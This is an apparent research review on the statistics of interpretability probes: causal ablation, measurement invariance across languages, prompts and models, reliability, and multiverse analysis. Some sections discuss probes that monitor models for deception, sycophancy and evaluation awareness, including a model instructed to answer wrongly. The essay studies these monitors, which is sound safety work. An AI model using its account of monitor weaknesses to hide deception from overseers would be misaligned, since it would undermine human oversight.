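In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied Gemma-2-9B when it was instructed to answer factual questions wrongly. Their probe separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98. The probe's direction also affected the model's answers, although the paper's title suggests another probe that reads an unused direction. Removing the direction flipped 18.1% of the model's true-or-false answers.

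Tiwari and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to split the activations into 16,384 features. They ranked the features by how closely each one aligned with the probe, and separately by how sensitive the model's answer was to small changes in it. The top features in the two rankings overlapped by only about 12%.

| Features removed | Answers that flipped |
|---|---|
| 16 features high in both rankings | 12% |
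| 16 features most aligned with the probe | 6–7% |
| 16 features chosen by alignment and how strongly they fire | 18% |
| 16 random features | Under 1% |

A feature that aligns closely with the probe but rarely fires contributes little to either the probe's score or the model's answer. The probe's weights alone are therefore a poor guide to what the model uses. Combining them with the features' activity identified 16 features whose removal had about as much effect as removing the whole direction.

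In one test, removing the features high in both rankings flipped 90 answers, 86 of them from "true" to "false". The published accuracies imply that at least 70 of these 86 answers were about true statements, even though fewer than half of all the model's "true" answers were. The features therefore seem to have carried evidence of truth, and removing them seems to have done more than create a general bias towards "false". Removing them lowered the model's accuracy from 40% to 33% rather than making the model more honest.

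These results come from one layer of one model. Together with the dates experiment, they show that a probe can decode a concept equally well whether or not the model depends on the direction the probe finds.

### Why a failed intervention does not prove absence

If steering or ablation has no effect, the network may not use the concept, but there are several other explanations:

- The direction may be good for reading and poor for intervening. With a cosine similarity of 0.25 to 0.46 between a probe and the difference of means, ablating the probe's direction leaves 89% to 97% of the length of the difference between the classes.
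- The layer may be wrong. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026), a probe reached 99.2% accuracy at layer 26, but the layers where the concept was easiest to read were not those where intervening changed behaviour most. PoolBench's weak steering in Llama may have a similar cause, since it used the last layer.
- Other parts of the network may do the same work. Removing any single attention head had no effect on the date calculations of Fadnavis and colleagues, but removing the top ten together lowered accuracy by 17 points.
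- Effects may cancel. Tiwari and colleagues flipped 31% of answers by removing 96 of the features high in both rankings, but only 10% by removing all 126.
- The outcome may be too coarse. An intervention can make a model less confident of an answer without reversing it, so a count of flipped answers would miss the change.
- The prompt may matter. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, dropping an instruction from Gemma's prompt cut the effect of steering towards truthfulness by about two thirds.

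A null result is more informative if another intervention at the same layer changes the same outcome. Intervening on the four directions that Fadnavis and colleagues found changes accuracy, which shows that the layer matters for the task and that accuracy can reveal an effect. The null result for the probe's directions is therefore good evidence that the model does not depend on them.

Successful steering also needs checks, because it may change more than the target. When Mueller and colleagues steered the feature most associated with each attribute, the change in that attribute averaged between 0.25 and 0.84 times the combined change in the others. At 0.25, the unintended changes add up to four times the intended one. For a sentiment feature, they would be spread over eight other values, such as past tense or science, so at that ratio each would change about half as much as the sentiment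 on average. Mueller and colleagues measured these changes with probes at the final layer, so some of the apparent spillover could come from probes that mix attributes. Having people or another model rate the generated text would help distinguish this from real spillover.

Steering can also push activations to values that never occur in ordinary text. *Causal Tongue-Tie* describes an intervention that avoids the most extreme values. It replaces one coordinate of a prompt's activations with the same coordinate from a paired prompt, then checks whether the answer flips. A flip is evidence that the model relies on that coordinate over a range that real prompts produce. If the answer stays the same, the model may still get the same information from somewhere else.

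## When can readings be compared across texts, prompts and models?

Readings from two groups can be compared when the score relates to the concept the same way in both, a property called measurement invariance. The groups might be emails in two languages, short and long texts, two prompt formats, two layers or two models. A probe can separate texts well within each group and still give a misleading comparison between the groups.

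Meredith (1993), in *Measurement Invariance, Factor Analysis and Factorial Invariance*, gives a formal definition. Let x be the score, w the level of the concept and v the group. The score is invariant if

F(x | w, v) = F(x | w)

where F is the distribution of the score. Once you know the concept level, knowing the group tells you nothing more about the score. The groups can still have different average scores. If French emails really are angrier than English ones, an invariant anger probe should score them higher.

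### Intercepts and loadings

The usual test fits a simple model in each group:

score = intercept + loading × concept level + error

The intercept is the expected score when the concept level is zero, and the loading is how much the score rises with each unit of the concept.

Suppose a company receives emails in English and French, each with an anger level from 0 to 10. In both languages, half the emails have a level of 4 and half a level of 6. The probe's loading is 0.5 in both languages, but its intercept is 1 in English and 2 in French.

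| | English | French |
|---|---|---|
| Average anger | 5 | 5 |
| Expected score at anger level 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Expected score at anger level 6 | 4 | 5 |
| Mean score | 3.5 | 4.5 |

The French customers appear angrier, although they aren't. If the errors have a standard deviation of 0.5, the AUROC for telling the angrier emails from the calmer ones is 0.92 in each language, so testing the languages separately would not reveal the problem. Testing them together would lower the AUROC to 0.84.

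A difference of 1 in mean scores could come from a higher intercept or from French emails that are two units angrier, and the means alone can't distinguish the two. Hirschfeld and von Brachel describe the same ambiguity for psychological scales. Psychologists usually address it by asking several questions about each concept, so they can spot one that works differently in one group. Probe researchers can also write texts with known levels of the concept and estimate the intercept and loading directly.

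### Four levels of invariance

*Measurement invariance in the social sciences* (Leitgöb, Seddig and colleagues, 2023) describes three levels of invariance, each stricter than the one before. Meredith's work adds a fourth, called strict invariance.

| Level | What is the same in every group | What a researcher can compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | The set of indicators that measure the concept | No sizes or averages |
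| Metric | The loadings as well | Differences within each group, and relationships with other variables |
| Scalar | The intercepts as well | Average levels of the concept |
| Strict | The error variances as well | Individual decisions based on a shared threshold |

An indicator is one of several measures of the concept, such as a question in a questionnaire or one of several anger probes. The email example has metric but not scalar invariance, so the company could compare how much an apology reduces anger in each language, but it couldn't tell which language's customers are angrier on average.

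Strict invariance matters for alarms. Meredith gives the example of an employment test that is noisier for one group, so that equally qualified people have different chances of being chosen. Suppose calm emails have an expected score of 3.5 in both English and French, and the alarm threshold is 5. If the errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 in English and 1.5 in French, about 0.1% of calm English emails and 16% of calm French ones will cause false alarms.

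### Short texts, long texts and long conversations

A maximum readout fails scalar invariance across text lengths because its intercept, the expected maximum for a text without the concept, increases with length. In the toy model of token scores, the intercept rises from 2.5 for 100 tokens to 3.9 for 10,000.

The loading can also change with text length. Adding 4 to the scores of four tokens raises the expected maximum by about 2.5 in the short text but only 1.2 in the long one, where the highest noise scores are already close to those of the concept tokens. Subtracting the average score of concept-free texts of the same length corrects the intercept but not the loading.

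The mean has the same intercept at every length. Its loading is also the same at every length if "more anger" means a larger share of angry tokens. If it means a larger number of them, the loading falls as the text gets longer, so four such tokens raise the mean by 0.16 in the short text and by 0.0016 in the long one. A researcher therefore has to define the concept level before testing invariance.

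Martorell and Bianchi provide a partial test across conversation turns by repeating their comparison of models told to express opposite extremes of a concept. For interest, the average gap in probe scores across eight models fell from 3.2 standard deviations in the first turn to 2.4 in later turns. For impulsivity, it fell from 2.5 to 1.9. The loadings may therefore have fallen by about a quarter, although the models could also have followed the instruction less closely as the conversation went on.

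This test can't detect a change in the intercept, because that would move both extremes equally and leave the gap between them the same. In ordinary conversations, the interest score fell by 0.51 standard deviations between turns 1 and 10. Some of that drop could come from a change in the intercept instead of a loss of interest.

### Different prompts rank models differently

The wording used to build a probe can determine whether larger models seem to have more or less of a concept. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) demonstrates this for evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it. Researchers commonly build a probe direction for it by contrasting prompts that announce a test with prompts that resemble ordinary use.

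Noël wrote six versions of each kind of prompt and combined them into 36 pairs, all containing the same tasks. For each pair, Noël built a difference-of-means direction in four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and tested it on the same 400 texts. The score was the largest distance between AUROC and 0.5 at any layer.

The correlation between this score and the logarithm of model size ranged from −0.988 to +0.939, depending on the prompts. It was positive for 21 pairs and negative for 15. Two earlier studies reported correlations with opposite signs, and both fall within this range.

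Correlations across four models vary a lot by chance, so the wide range alone is weak evidence. Noël's stronger evidence is that the slopes from two halves of the 400 test texts agreed, with an estimated reliability of 0.874. The directions also depended on the wording of the prompts. Two directions built from the same pair of prompts but different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, while directions from different pairs averaged 0.37.

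Giving every model a common scale would not solve this problem, because AUROC already ignores units and intercepts. Noël measured the problem with generalizability theory, which estimates how much of a score's variation comes from each part of a study's design. Differences between the models accounted for only 0.8% of the variance. The reliability of a comparison between models is

M / (M + P/k + I/n + R/(kn))

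Here M is the variance between models, P is the variance from prompts affecting models differently, I is the variance from samples of test items affecting models differently, and R is the remaining error. The study uses k pairs of prompts and n samples of items.

The reliability was 0.018 with one pair of prompts and one sample of items. Unlimited items would raise it only to 0.021, while unlimited prompts with the study's own items would raise it to 0.541. Noël estimates that about nine pairs would reach the conventional standard of 0.80 if the models differed as much as published scores suggest. They differed much less in Noël's data, where the four models' averages over all 36 pairs spanned only 0.023, compared with 0.102 for their published scores.

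Noël implemented the same published method in 12 ways, varying readout choices such as which layers to include and whether to drop whitespace tokens before averaging. These choices accounted for 27.5% of the variance, more than any other single source.

A direction could also score well by tracking the style of the test texts, since a classifier that only counted words could separate the "test" texts from the "ordinary use" texts with an AUROC of 0.993. Not every published trend disappeared on reanalysis. In a study of 15 models by Chaudhary and colleagues, the correlation with size fell only from 0.600 to 0.561 when Noël corrected for picking the best layer. Noël could not repeat the prompt experiment on those models.

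### When the format becomes part of the vector

Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, found that the format of a task can change a concept's vector almost completely. They showed four models examples of relations such as antonyms, using open-ended questions in English, open-ended questions in French or Spanish, and multiple-choice questions in English. They then built two kinds of vector by adding up the outputs of selected attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between tokens:

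- For function vectors, they chose the heads that did most to produce the correct answer.
- For concept vectors, they chose the heads whose outputs were most consistent for the same relation across formats.

Function vectors for the same relation were nearly perpendicular when one came from open-ended questions and the other from multiple-choice questions. Concept vectors were more alike across formats, but that is partly because Opiełka and colleagues chose the heads for their consistency.

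Steering gives more independent evidence. In one test, Llama-3.1-70B saw examples of antonyms followed by examples of translation into French, then the word "salty". Opiełka and colleagues added an antonym vector and recorded which token's probability rose most, in percentage points:

| Format used to build the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended, English | "sweet" (+56) | "sweet" (+49) |
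| Open-ended, French | "su", probably the start of "sucré" (+31) | "sweet" (+54) |
| Multiple choice | An opening bracket (+53) | "sweet" (+35) |

The function vector built from multiple-choice questions therefore encoded the answer format as well as the relation. A probe trained on one format could mix format and relation in the same way, although function vectors are not probe directions. Concept vectors had little effect when the prompt contained no examples of the relation.

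### Contradictory scores from different layers

*Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar problem across the layers of image-recognition networks. The paper tests Kim and colleagues' concept activation vectors and the score that measures how often a small step along a vector raises a class's output. In a network trained on artificial images of shapes, the score for "cross" suggested a positive influence on the class "solid red squares" in one layer and a negative influence in the next. Yet probes could decode the shape concepts with over 93% accuracy in every layer.

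Such extreme disagreement was uncommon. For each concept and class, Nicolson and colleagues calculated

consistency = |2(p − 0.5)|

where p is the share of layers whose score is above the average for random vectors. The mean was 0.841 for the artificial images and 0.868 for a ResNet-50 trained on photographs. The layers split evenly in 5.5% and 2.1% of cases. In 23% and 14% of cases, at least a quarter of the layers disagreed with the majority.

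Nicolson and colleagues also explain why vectors from two layers rarely have the same effect. If f is the computation between the layers, equal effects on every input would require

f(a + v₁) = f(a) + v₂

They prove that this holds only if f is the sum of a linear function and a function that repeats every time the input moves by v₁. A real network is unlikely to satisfy this condition exactly. They speculate that the vectors capture different components of the same concept. So even when a concept can be decoded well from both layers, their scores may not be comparable. Comparing training checkpoints raises a similar problem. Wilam found that a neuron's response shrank in raw units but grew in standardised ones.

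### Why models are the hardest to compare

Activations from different models have no common unit, zero point or set of axes. Most transformers normalise the input to each layer, so multiplying the token embeddings and everything the layers add to them by ten would have almost no effect on the model's output, but it would make the scores from a fixed probe direction ten times as large.

Roberts, Roberts and Tsoukiàs (2025), in *Meaningful, Useful and Legitimate Information in the Use of Index Numbers*, call a statement meaningful only if its truth doesn't depend on an arbitrary choice of scale. For example, 80 degrees is twice 40 degrees in Fahrenheit, but the same two temperatures don't have that ratio in Celsius. A statement that involves several scales must stay true when each scale is changed separately. "Model A has a higher anger score than model B" fails this test because moving A's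 zero point could reverse it.

To compare readings from two models, a researcher has to assume that something is equal in both. Suppose a neutral email scores 2 in model A and −40 in model B, and a furious email scores 12 in A and 160 in B. If the researcher sets the neutral email to 0 and the furious one to 1 in both models, a third email that scores 7 in A and 80 in B has a reading of 0.5 in A and 0.6 in B.

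Using these two reference emails as anchors makes sense if the concept is the anger expressed in a text, because both models receive the same texts. It doesn't work if the concept is a state of the model, such as its own anger or its awareness of being tested. If model B responded twice as strongly as model A to every email, rescaling would erase the difference the researcher wanted to measure.

Some readouts also work in one model and fail in another. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* reports that a last-token probe worked in five models and did best in their middle or later layers. In Nemotron3-49B, it separated test prompts from ordinary ones only in the first few layers and was near chance in the rest, so the paper added a mean over the prompt tokens for that model. Comparing Nemotron's mean with the other models' last-token scores would mix differences between models with differences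 between readouts.

Probe quality can vary across models too. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) removed directions that scored 0.632, 0.710 and 0.778 on its measure of quality. Only removing the highest-scoring direction changed behaviour, reducing the rate of flipped answers by 4.8 percentage points. A researcher who ignored these scores might conclude that the other models don't use the concept, when their directions may have been worse.

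### Changing the numbers but not the function

We can check whether a reading depends on arbitrary features of a network by changing those features without changing what the network computes. Cha, Kim and colleagues (2026) did this in *Function-Preserving Audits of Visual Weight Readers*, using small networks that each stored one image in their weights. They trained classifiers, called readers, to identify the image from the network. They then reordered the neurons, multiplied each neuron's incoming weights by a positive number, and divided its outgoing weights by the same number. The network still produced the same image.

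| Reader for six kinds of shape | Accuracy on original networks | Accuracy after reordering and rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| Statistics of the weights | 96.7% | 24.2% |
| Statistics of normalised weights | 97.5% | 97.5% |
| The network's outputs | 100% | 100% |

The first reader's high accuracy depended on how the networks happened to store their images. In a separate test on photographs, Cha and colleagues found a smaller effect in a released reader that used the networks' internal activations. A change that preserved the images altered 22.0% of its predictions but lowered its accuracy only from 57.8% to 54.4%. Some wrong answers became right or changed to other wrong answers, so checking accuracy alone would have missed most of the changes.

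One way to test a concept probe is to rescale the network's activations without changing its output, refit the probe, and check whether the differences between its scores change. Suppose the next layer reads the activations directly, without normalising them. Multiplying one coordinate by 10 and dividing the next layer's weights for it by 10 leaves the output unchanged. But in a refitted difference-of-means probe, that coordinate's contribution to the score grows a hundredfold, because both the activation and the probe's weight are ten times as large. Dividing each probe weight by the coordinate's variance, as Martorell and Bianchi do, prevents this. A probe that corrects for the full covariance also gives the same score differences when a reversible linear change mixes the coordinates. These corrections make the reading less arbitrary but not necessarily valid, since a probe that gave every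 text the same score would also pass the test.

### Is the measurement wrong, or are the groups different?

A failed invariance test can itself be a finding, because the network may represent the concept differently in each group. *An essay on measurement and factorial invariance* argues that the stricter levels of invariance may matter less in basic research, where such differences can be interesting, but that fairness usually requires strict invariance. For example, an interpretability researcher might study why a network's anger directions differ between English and French, while an operator who applies one alarm threshold to both languages needs to correct for the difference.

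The function vectors built from French prompts, for example, steered the model towards French antonyms, so their dependence on language was a real difference in what they did.

This explanation fits Noël's results less well. Noël used all 36 directions in a model to score activations from the same 400 texts, so the model's state on those texts could not have changed with the prompts. The model might represent several kinds of evaluation along different directions, but then models could not be ranked by a single "evaluation awareness".

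The two explanations are harder to separate if the prompt also changes during scoring. *The Unsampled Truth* (2026) points out that in personality tests for language models, the prompt is both the measuring instrument and part of the respondent, because it defines the persona that answers. Adding "this is a test" to a prompt could likewise change the model's state, how the probe reads that state, or both.

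Using several indicators of a concept can help make readings comparable. Reise, Widaman and Pugh (1993) explain in *Confirmatory Factor Analysis and Item Response Theory* that a common scale requires full or partial invariance. Under partial invariance, some indicators behave the same way in every group and serve as anchors, while the others can differ. *Parent-Adolescent Discrepancies in Perceiving Parental Psychological Control and Autonomy Support* uses the rule that at least two indicators of each concept should have equal intercepts across groups.

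Suppose the company scores its emails with five anger probes trained on different labels. If only one probe gives French emails higher scores, the difference probably comes from that probe. If all five do, the French emails may be angrier or the probes may share a bias, and adding more probes with the same bias won't show which.

Anchor texts provide a better test. The company could translate English emails into French and ask bilingual readers to confirm that the anger hasn't changed. If the translations score 0.4 higher than the originals, the intercept explains 0.4 of the gap of 1. Given the loading of 0.5, the remaining 0.6 suggests that French customers are angrier by 1.2 units. Translating both calm and furious emails would also show whether the loading is the same in both languages. The match doesn't have to be perfect, since an offset of 0.05 would hardly affect a gap of 1, and Leitgöb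 and colleagues describe methods that allow small differences between groups.

The translated emails alone can't show whether the offset exists because the probe responds to French words or because the model treats the same complaint as angrier in French. To find out, the company could check whether the model also apologises more often to the French versions or rates them as angrier. If it does, the offset probably reflects a real difference in the model. The company should still subtract the offset when comparing customers, but keep it when asking whether the model treats the two languages equally.

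## When readouts conflict, is one of them wrong?

A readout can be right for one claim and wrong for another, so a conflict between two readouts doesn't always mean that one is faulty. Suppose a 400-token reply contains one short passage with very high deception scores and nothing else unusual. The reply has a high maximum, a nearly ordinary mean and an ordinary last-token score. A researcher could interpret these numbers in three ways:

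| View | Conclusion about the reply | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| The readouts are noisy estimates of one quantity. | It is moderately deceptive, but the estimate is uncertain. | Average the readouts. |
| Each readout has its own estimand, meaning the exact quantity that it should estimate. | It has a high peak and a small total amount of deception, with little sign of it at the end. | Report each readout with its estimand. |
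| The best readout is the one that best predicts an outcome that matters. | The answer depends on the outcome, such as whether a reviewer finds a lie. | Compare the readouts on cases with known outcomes. |

### Averaging noisy estimates

Averaging the readouts should give a better estimate if they all estimate the same quantity, but the toy model of token scores shows how averaging can go wrong. The table gives each readout's expected rise above an empty text, in standard deviations of that readout across empty texts.

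| Readout | One strong passage | Weak evidence throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.8 | 4.0 |
| Maximum | 5.3 | 0.5 |
| Last token | 0 | 0.2 |
| Average of the three | 2.0 | 1.6 |

The average of the mean and the maximum varies by about 0.6 from noise alone, so it barely distinguishes two replies that both readouts separate easily. It is also worse than the maximum at detecting the strong passage, which raises the average by only 2.0, or 3.3 of its standard deviations. The mean and the maximum differ systematically, depending on how concentrated the evidence is, and averaging can't cancel a systematic difference.

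Averaging does help with differences that have no meaning, such as those between probes trained on different random samples. To plan it, a researcher needs to know how much variation comes from each source. Generalizability theory, which Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972 and Noël used to compare models, provides this breakdown. Classical test theory instead puts all measurement error into a single term, as *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) explains. For concept probes, the procedure would be:

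1. Score the same texts for several concepts, with several readouts, training samples and random seeds, in every combination.
2. Estimate how much of the variance comes from each source and from interactions between sources.
3. Use these estimates to predict how reliable the scores would be with more readouts, samples or seeds.

The invented matrix for anger and deception, in which the readout mattered as much as the concept, splits like this:

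| Source | Share of variance | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Texts | 15% | Some texts score higher on both concepts with both readouts. |
| Texts × concepts | 30% | Some texts are angrier than they are deceptive, or the reverse, with both readouts. |
| Texts × readouts | 45% | Some texts have high maxima but low means, or the reverse, for both concepts. |
| Noise | 10% | Scores change when the researcher retrains the probe. |

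The 45% for texts × readouts is method variance. For a researcher who wants to rank texts by anger, the signal is the 15% and 30% combined. With R readouts and S training samples for each, the reliability of the average score is

0.45 / (0.45 + 0.45/R + 0.10/(RS))

With one readout and one training sample, this is 0.45. Ten training samples raise it only to 0.49, and unlimited samples would raise it to 0.50. Three readouts with one sample each raise it to 0.71. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) similarly argues that, in benchmarks that use language models as judges, adding test questions can't remove the variance caused by different judges favouring different systems.

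### The intraclass correlation

The intraclass correlation, or ICC, is a simpler summary of reliability. It is the share of the variance that comes from stable differences between the things measured:

ICC = variance between texts / (variance between texts + variance within texts)

The variance within texts is how much the readings of the same text differ. An ICC of 1 means that every reading of a text gives the same score. Researchers conventionally treat values below 0.5 as poor and values above 0.75 as good. In the example, the ICC of anger scores across readouts is 0.45. Researchers can split the variance to find out whether a study needs more repeats or more models. A single ICC can't show this, as *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for auditing the brands that language models recommend, points out.

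The ICC also depends on how varied the texts are. If the variance within texts is 1, the ICC is 0.9 when the texts' true scores have a variance of 9 but only 0.5 when they have a variance of 1, even though the probe is equally precise in both cases. Agarwal used the ICC to check whether PoolBench's results agreed across layers. The averages for the three models were between 0.86 and 0.92, but the value for causation and contrast in Llama was 0.34. Most pooling rules score about the same on those two concepts, so there are few stable differences between rules to compare across layers.

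Studies with few models give very uncertain estimates. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) analysed five models' safety scores on four benchmarks, using four scaffolds (the software and instructions around a model). It estimated reliability at 0.25, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.88.

Probe researchers could copy the design of a study of automated essay scoring. *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026) scored 300 writers on two tasks, using every combination of six text encoders and four scoring methods, which gave 14,400 scores. A probe study could replace writers with texts, encoders with layers, and scoring methods with readouts. The essay study has only one score for each combination of writer, task, encoder and scoring method, so it can't separate noise from effects specific to one combination. Retraining each probe several times would solve this in a probe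 study.

### When each readout has its own estimand

The calculation above counts disagreement between readouts as error. That makes sense if the readouts are interchangeable samples from a larger set and the researcher wants a conclusion that holds across the set. But Campbell and Fiske pointed out that the variance one researcher attributes to method can be what another wants to measure. If the claim is only about the peak, the texts × readouts variance counts as signal, and the reliability of a single maximum score rises from 0.45 to 0.90.

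Shin (2026), in *Exposure is not manifestation*, shows how much a change of target can matter. Shin generated 360 pairs of replies. For one reply in each pair, the prompt encouraged sycophancy, emotional dependence or false memories, and for the other it encouraged honesty. Each reply then had two labels:

- Exposure: did the prompt encourage the behaviour?
- Manifestation: did the behaviour appear in the reply, according to a language model?

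Only 61% of the replies to encouraging prompts showed the behaviour. Shin then compared a mean-pooled probe, fitted separately for each label on a small model, with a much larger language model acting as a judge. The table gives the AUROCs.

| Label | Probe | Judge, yes or no | Judge, confidence score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 0.804 | 0.718 | 0.834 |
| Manifestation | 0.690 | 0.811 | 0.958 |

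The probe was better than the yes-or-no judge at detecting exposure but worse at detecting manifestation. When the judge gave a confidence score instead, the two were statistically tied on exposure and the judge was far better on manifestation. In both comparisons, switching between the two labels changed the gap between probe and judge by 0.21 to 0.24. A researcher who reported only "sycophancy detection" could therefore conclude that either method is better.

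The comparison with confidence scores is fairer, because the yes-or-no judge answered only a question about manifestation, even when Shin graded it on exposure. The manifestation results are less certain than the exposure results. The manifestation labels come from a single automatic judge, and two large language models may agree partly because they make the same mistakes.

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) argues that every conclusion about a network's mechanism depends partly on how researchers measured it. It also recommends treating whatever is offered as the explanation, such as a neuron or a circuit, as a hypothesis. Applied to readouts, this means that a high maximum alone doesn't show that deception occurs in short bursts. That is a hypothesis about the text, which the mean, the maximum and the positions of the high scores can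 all help to test.

The view that conflicting readouts measure different things can excuse any conflict. Two probes trained with different random seeds are different statistics, but both are meant to measure the same concept. Naming an estimand also doesn't show that a readout measures it. The maximum score in a reply is supposed to measure the strongest evidence of deception, but it might come from a misleading token, like the digits in "NAME_1" that gave some emotion directions their highest scores.

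Researchers can check an estimand by editing the text. Take the reply with one deceptive passage:

| Edit | What should happen |
|---|---|
| Replace the passage with an honest one of the same length. | The maximum should fall to an ordinary level. |
| Add a second deceptive passage in place of honest text. | The mean's rise should roughly double, and the maximum should change little. |
| Move the passage to the end. | The last-token score should rise, and the maximum should stay about the same. |

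These predictions are approximate for real models, because attention carries information from a passage to later tokens. But if the maximum stayed high after the passage was removed, it would be wrong as evidence about that passage. If all the scores changed as predicted, they would conflict because of how deception is distributed in the reply.

### When an outcome decides

Researchers who choose the readout that best predicts an outcome don't have to define the "amount" of deception. If reviewers flag any reply that contains a lie, a maximum or a windowed maximum is likely to do best on the example. If readers instead rate how deceptive the whole reply is, the mean might do better. The Gemini tests support this approach for monitors, since pooling rules that looked similar on short prompts differed greatly in practice.

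But a different outcome can favour a different readout. In PoolBench, some of the best rules for detecting a concept were poor for steering. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* compares a probe with the entropy of the first answer token, which measures how spread out the model's predictions are, on 4,000 factual questions. With refusals included, the probe was better than entropy at predicting whether the model would answer correctly in at least one of six attempts. It was no better at distinguishing errors the model repeated consistently from errors it didn't.

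Even with one outcome in mind, the exact criterion matters. The paper also steered models towards saying "I don't know", but only on questions that a readout flagged. To pass, a readout had to meet two conditions in comparison with steering on every question:

- It had to keep at least 80% of the extra "I don't know" answers on the questions where the model's errors were inconsistent.
- It had to cause at most half as many "I don't know" answers on questions the model had answered correctly.

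The probe passed only in Qwen, and the entropy passed only in Llama. In Gemma, the probe's failure depended on a difference of one question, since it lost four correct answers out of 644 and unrestricted steering lost five. The probe did better than unrestricted steering in all three models under a different criterion, which set the strength of unrestricted steering so that both methods lost the same number of correct answers. A researcher who chose the criterion after seeing these results could make the probe look good or bad.

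Predicting an outcome also doesn't show that a probe measures the concept it's named after. Klein's probes predicted opinions of a restaurant's service well, but they responded strongly to opinions of its food too. For hidden deception, researchers may not have reliable outcomes to predict.

### Multiverse analysis

Researchers can also test whether a claim depends on their choices by running every defensible combination of them. This is called a multiverse analysis, which Steegen and colleagues proposed for psychology in 2016. A probe study with four pooling rules, five layers, two direction estimators and three baselines would have 120 combinations. The researcher would report the share of combinations in which the claim holds and the choices that change the result most.

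The share of combinations in which a claim holds depends on which options the researcher includes, so a claim that holds in 80% of them doesn't necessarily have an 80% chance of being true. Suppose a claim holds with the mean but not with the maximum. If the researcher includes one version of each, the claim holds in 50% of combinations. Adding three near-copies of the mean, such as an average that leaves out punctuation, raises this to 80% without adding any real evidence.

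Combinations of choices that estimate different quantities also belong in separate analyses. *Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026) kept linear and logistic regressions apart for this reason when it reanalysed a social science study. For a probe, claims about the peak and claims about the average amount could each have their own multiverse analysis. Both might vary the layer and training sample, but the first might also vary the window length and the second the treatment of punctuation.

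Generalizability theory splits a score's variance by source, which shows how reliable the score is and what would improve it. Multiverse analysis works for claims that aren't scores, such as "the concept appears mainly in the later layers". The results of both depend on which options the study includes, so *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) recommends a small pilot that varies the conditions that will vary in use.

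### Evidence from other interpretability measurements

The closest evidence on concept probes is Noël's comparison of 12 implementations of one method. Three larger studies cover other interpretability measurements, but they are only analogies because none of them varies how researchers pool a probe's scores.

Researchers often judge sparse autoencoder features by asking one language model to describe a feature and another to score the description. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) tests how stable four such scores are in two models by varying the source of the texts, the random choice of example texts, the model that writes the description and the description's wording. It also compares three autoencoder architectures, which is the kind of comparison researchers use these scores to make.

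The architecture accounted for at most 3% of the variance in seven of the eight combinations of score and model, and 15% in the eighth. Simulation scores measure how well a feature's description predicts its activation at each token. In the smaller model, the source and choice of texts together accounted for 88% of the variance in these scores. Across random choices of examples, their ICC was slightly below zero in both models. For one feature, five sets of examples produced nearly identical descriptions, but the scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.73.

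A small share of the variance for architecture could also mean that the three architectures are about equally interpretable, so it doesn't prove that the scores would miss a large difference. The percentages are also rough, because the published variance model has no term for cases where a new set of examples raises one feature's score and lowers another's.

Van der Ben and colleagues say that average scores stay stable and hide changes in individual features. This is true of some scores, but the average simulation score in the smaller model ranged from −0.12 to 0.52 across the five sets of examples. Comparing two architectures on different sets could therefore be badly misleading.

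Differences between text sources are harder to judge, because a feature may really be easier to describe on Wikipedia than on computer code, so a difference in scores could be informative. But scores were also unstable between two collections of general web text, where van der Ben and colleagues consider this explanation unlikely.

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) is a multiverse analysis of circuit discovery, which looks for a small set of connections in a network that accounts for a behaviour. GPT-2 small had to complete sentences such as "Ana and Leo went out, and Leo gave the keys to" with the right name. Mahale varied seven choices in the analysis, taking every option from published software, and converted each circuit into a short statement about its size and the layers it mainly used.

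Of 15,840 combinations of choices, 7,561 produced a circuit. Two randomly chosen combinations led to different statements 73% of the time. The most common statement, based on 41% of the circuits, was that the behaviour is located in the early layers. The next most common, based on 28%, was that it is located in the late layers. Holding the most influential choice constant, the metric for evaluating circuits, lowered the disagreement only to 59%.

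Much of this disagreement came from the circuits' sizes. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size and left size out of the statement, disagreement fell to 27%. For random circuits it was 38%, so the discovered circuits contained some information about location. Some of the combinations may also not have been defensible. A third of the circuits had only ten connections, and accuracy was about 51% for the smallest circuits and 95% for the largest. An analyst who required a circuit to perform the task would probably reject many of the small ones. The study covers one small model and one task.

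Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, separate two causes of unstable circuits. The first is the sample of inputs, because a study uses a limited number of them to estimate each connection's average causal effect over all possible inputs. When the researchers redrew their inputs from the same dataset, pairs of circuits shared an average of 56% of the connections that appeared in either one. The second cause is the method. In one task, changing two settings produced circuits of 10 and 28 connections that, based on the published overlap, shared only three. These circuits gave a different answer from the full model in 20% and 19% of cases, so how well they predicted the model's answers couldn't be used to choose between them.

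Using more inputs should reduce instability from sampling, but it may not reduce differences between methods. Some settings also change what is being measured. For example, Méloux and colleagues found different circuits when they added more noise to the input. They interpret the added noise as testing which connections respond to large disturbances instead of small ones.

Even complete data can sometimes fit more than one explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny network to report whether exactly one of its two inputs was 1. They checked every possible circuit and found 85 that performed the task perfectly. They count two explanations as conflicting only if both have the same goal and simplify the network in the same way.

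A high maximum and a low mean don't conflict when one describes the peak and the other the average amount. Two probes that are both meant to find the most deceptive passage do conflict if they choose different passages. If they still disagree after retraining on more data, researchers could replace each chosen passage with honest text and check how the scores change. This could show whether either probe is responding to deception.

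## What should a safety decision ask of a probe reading?

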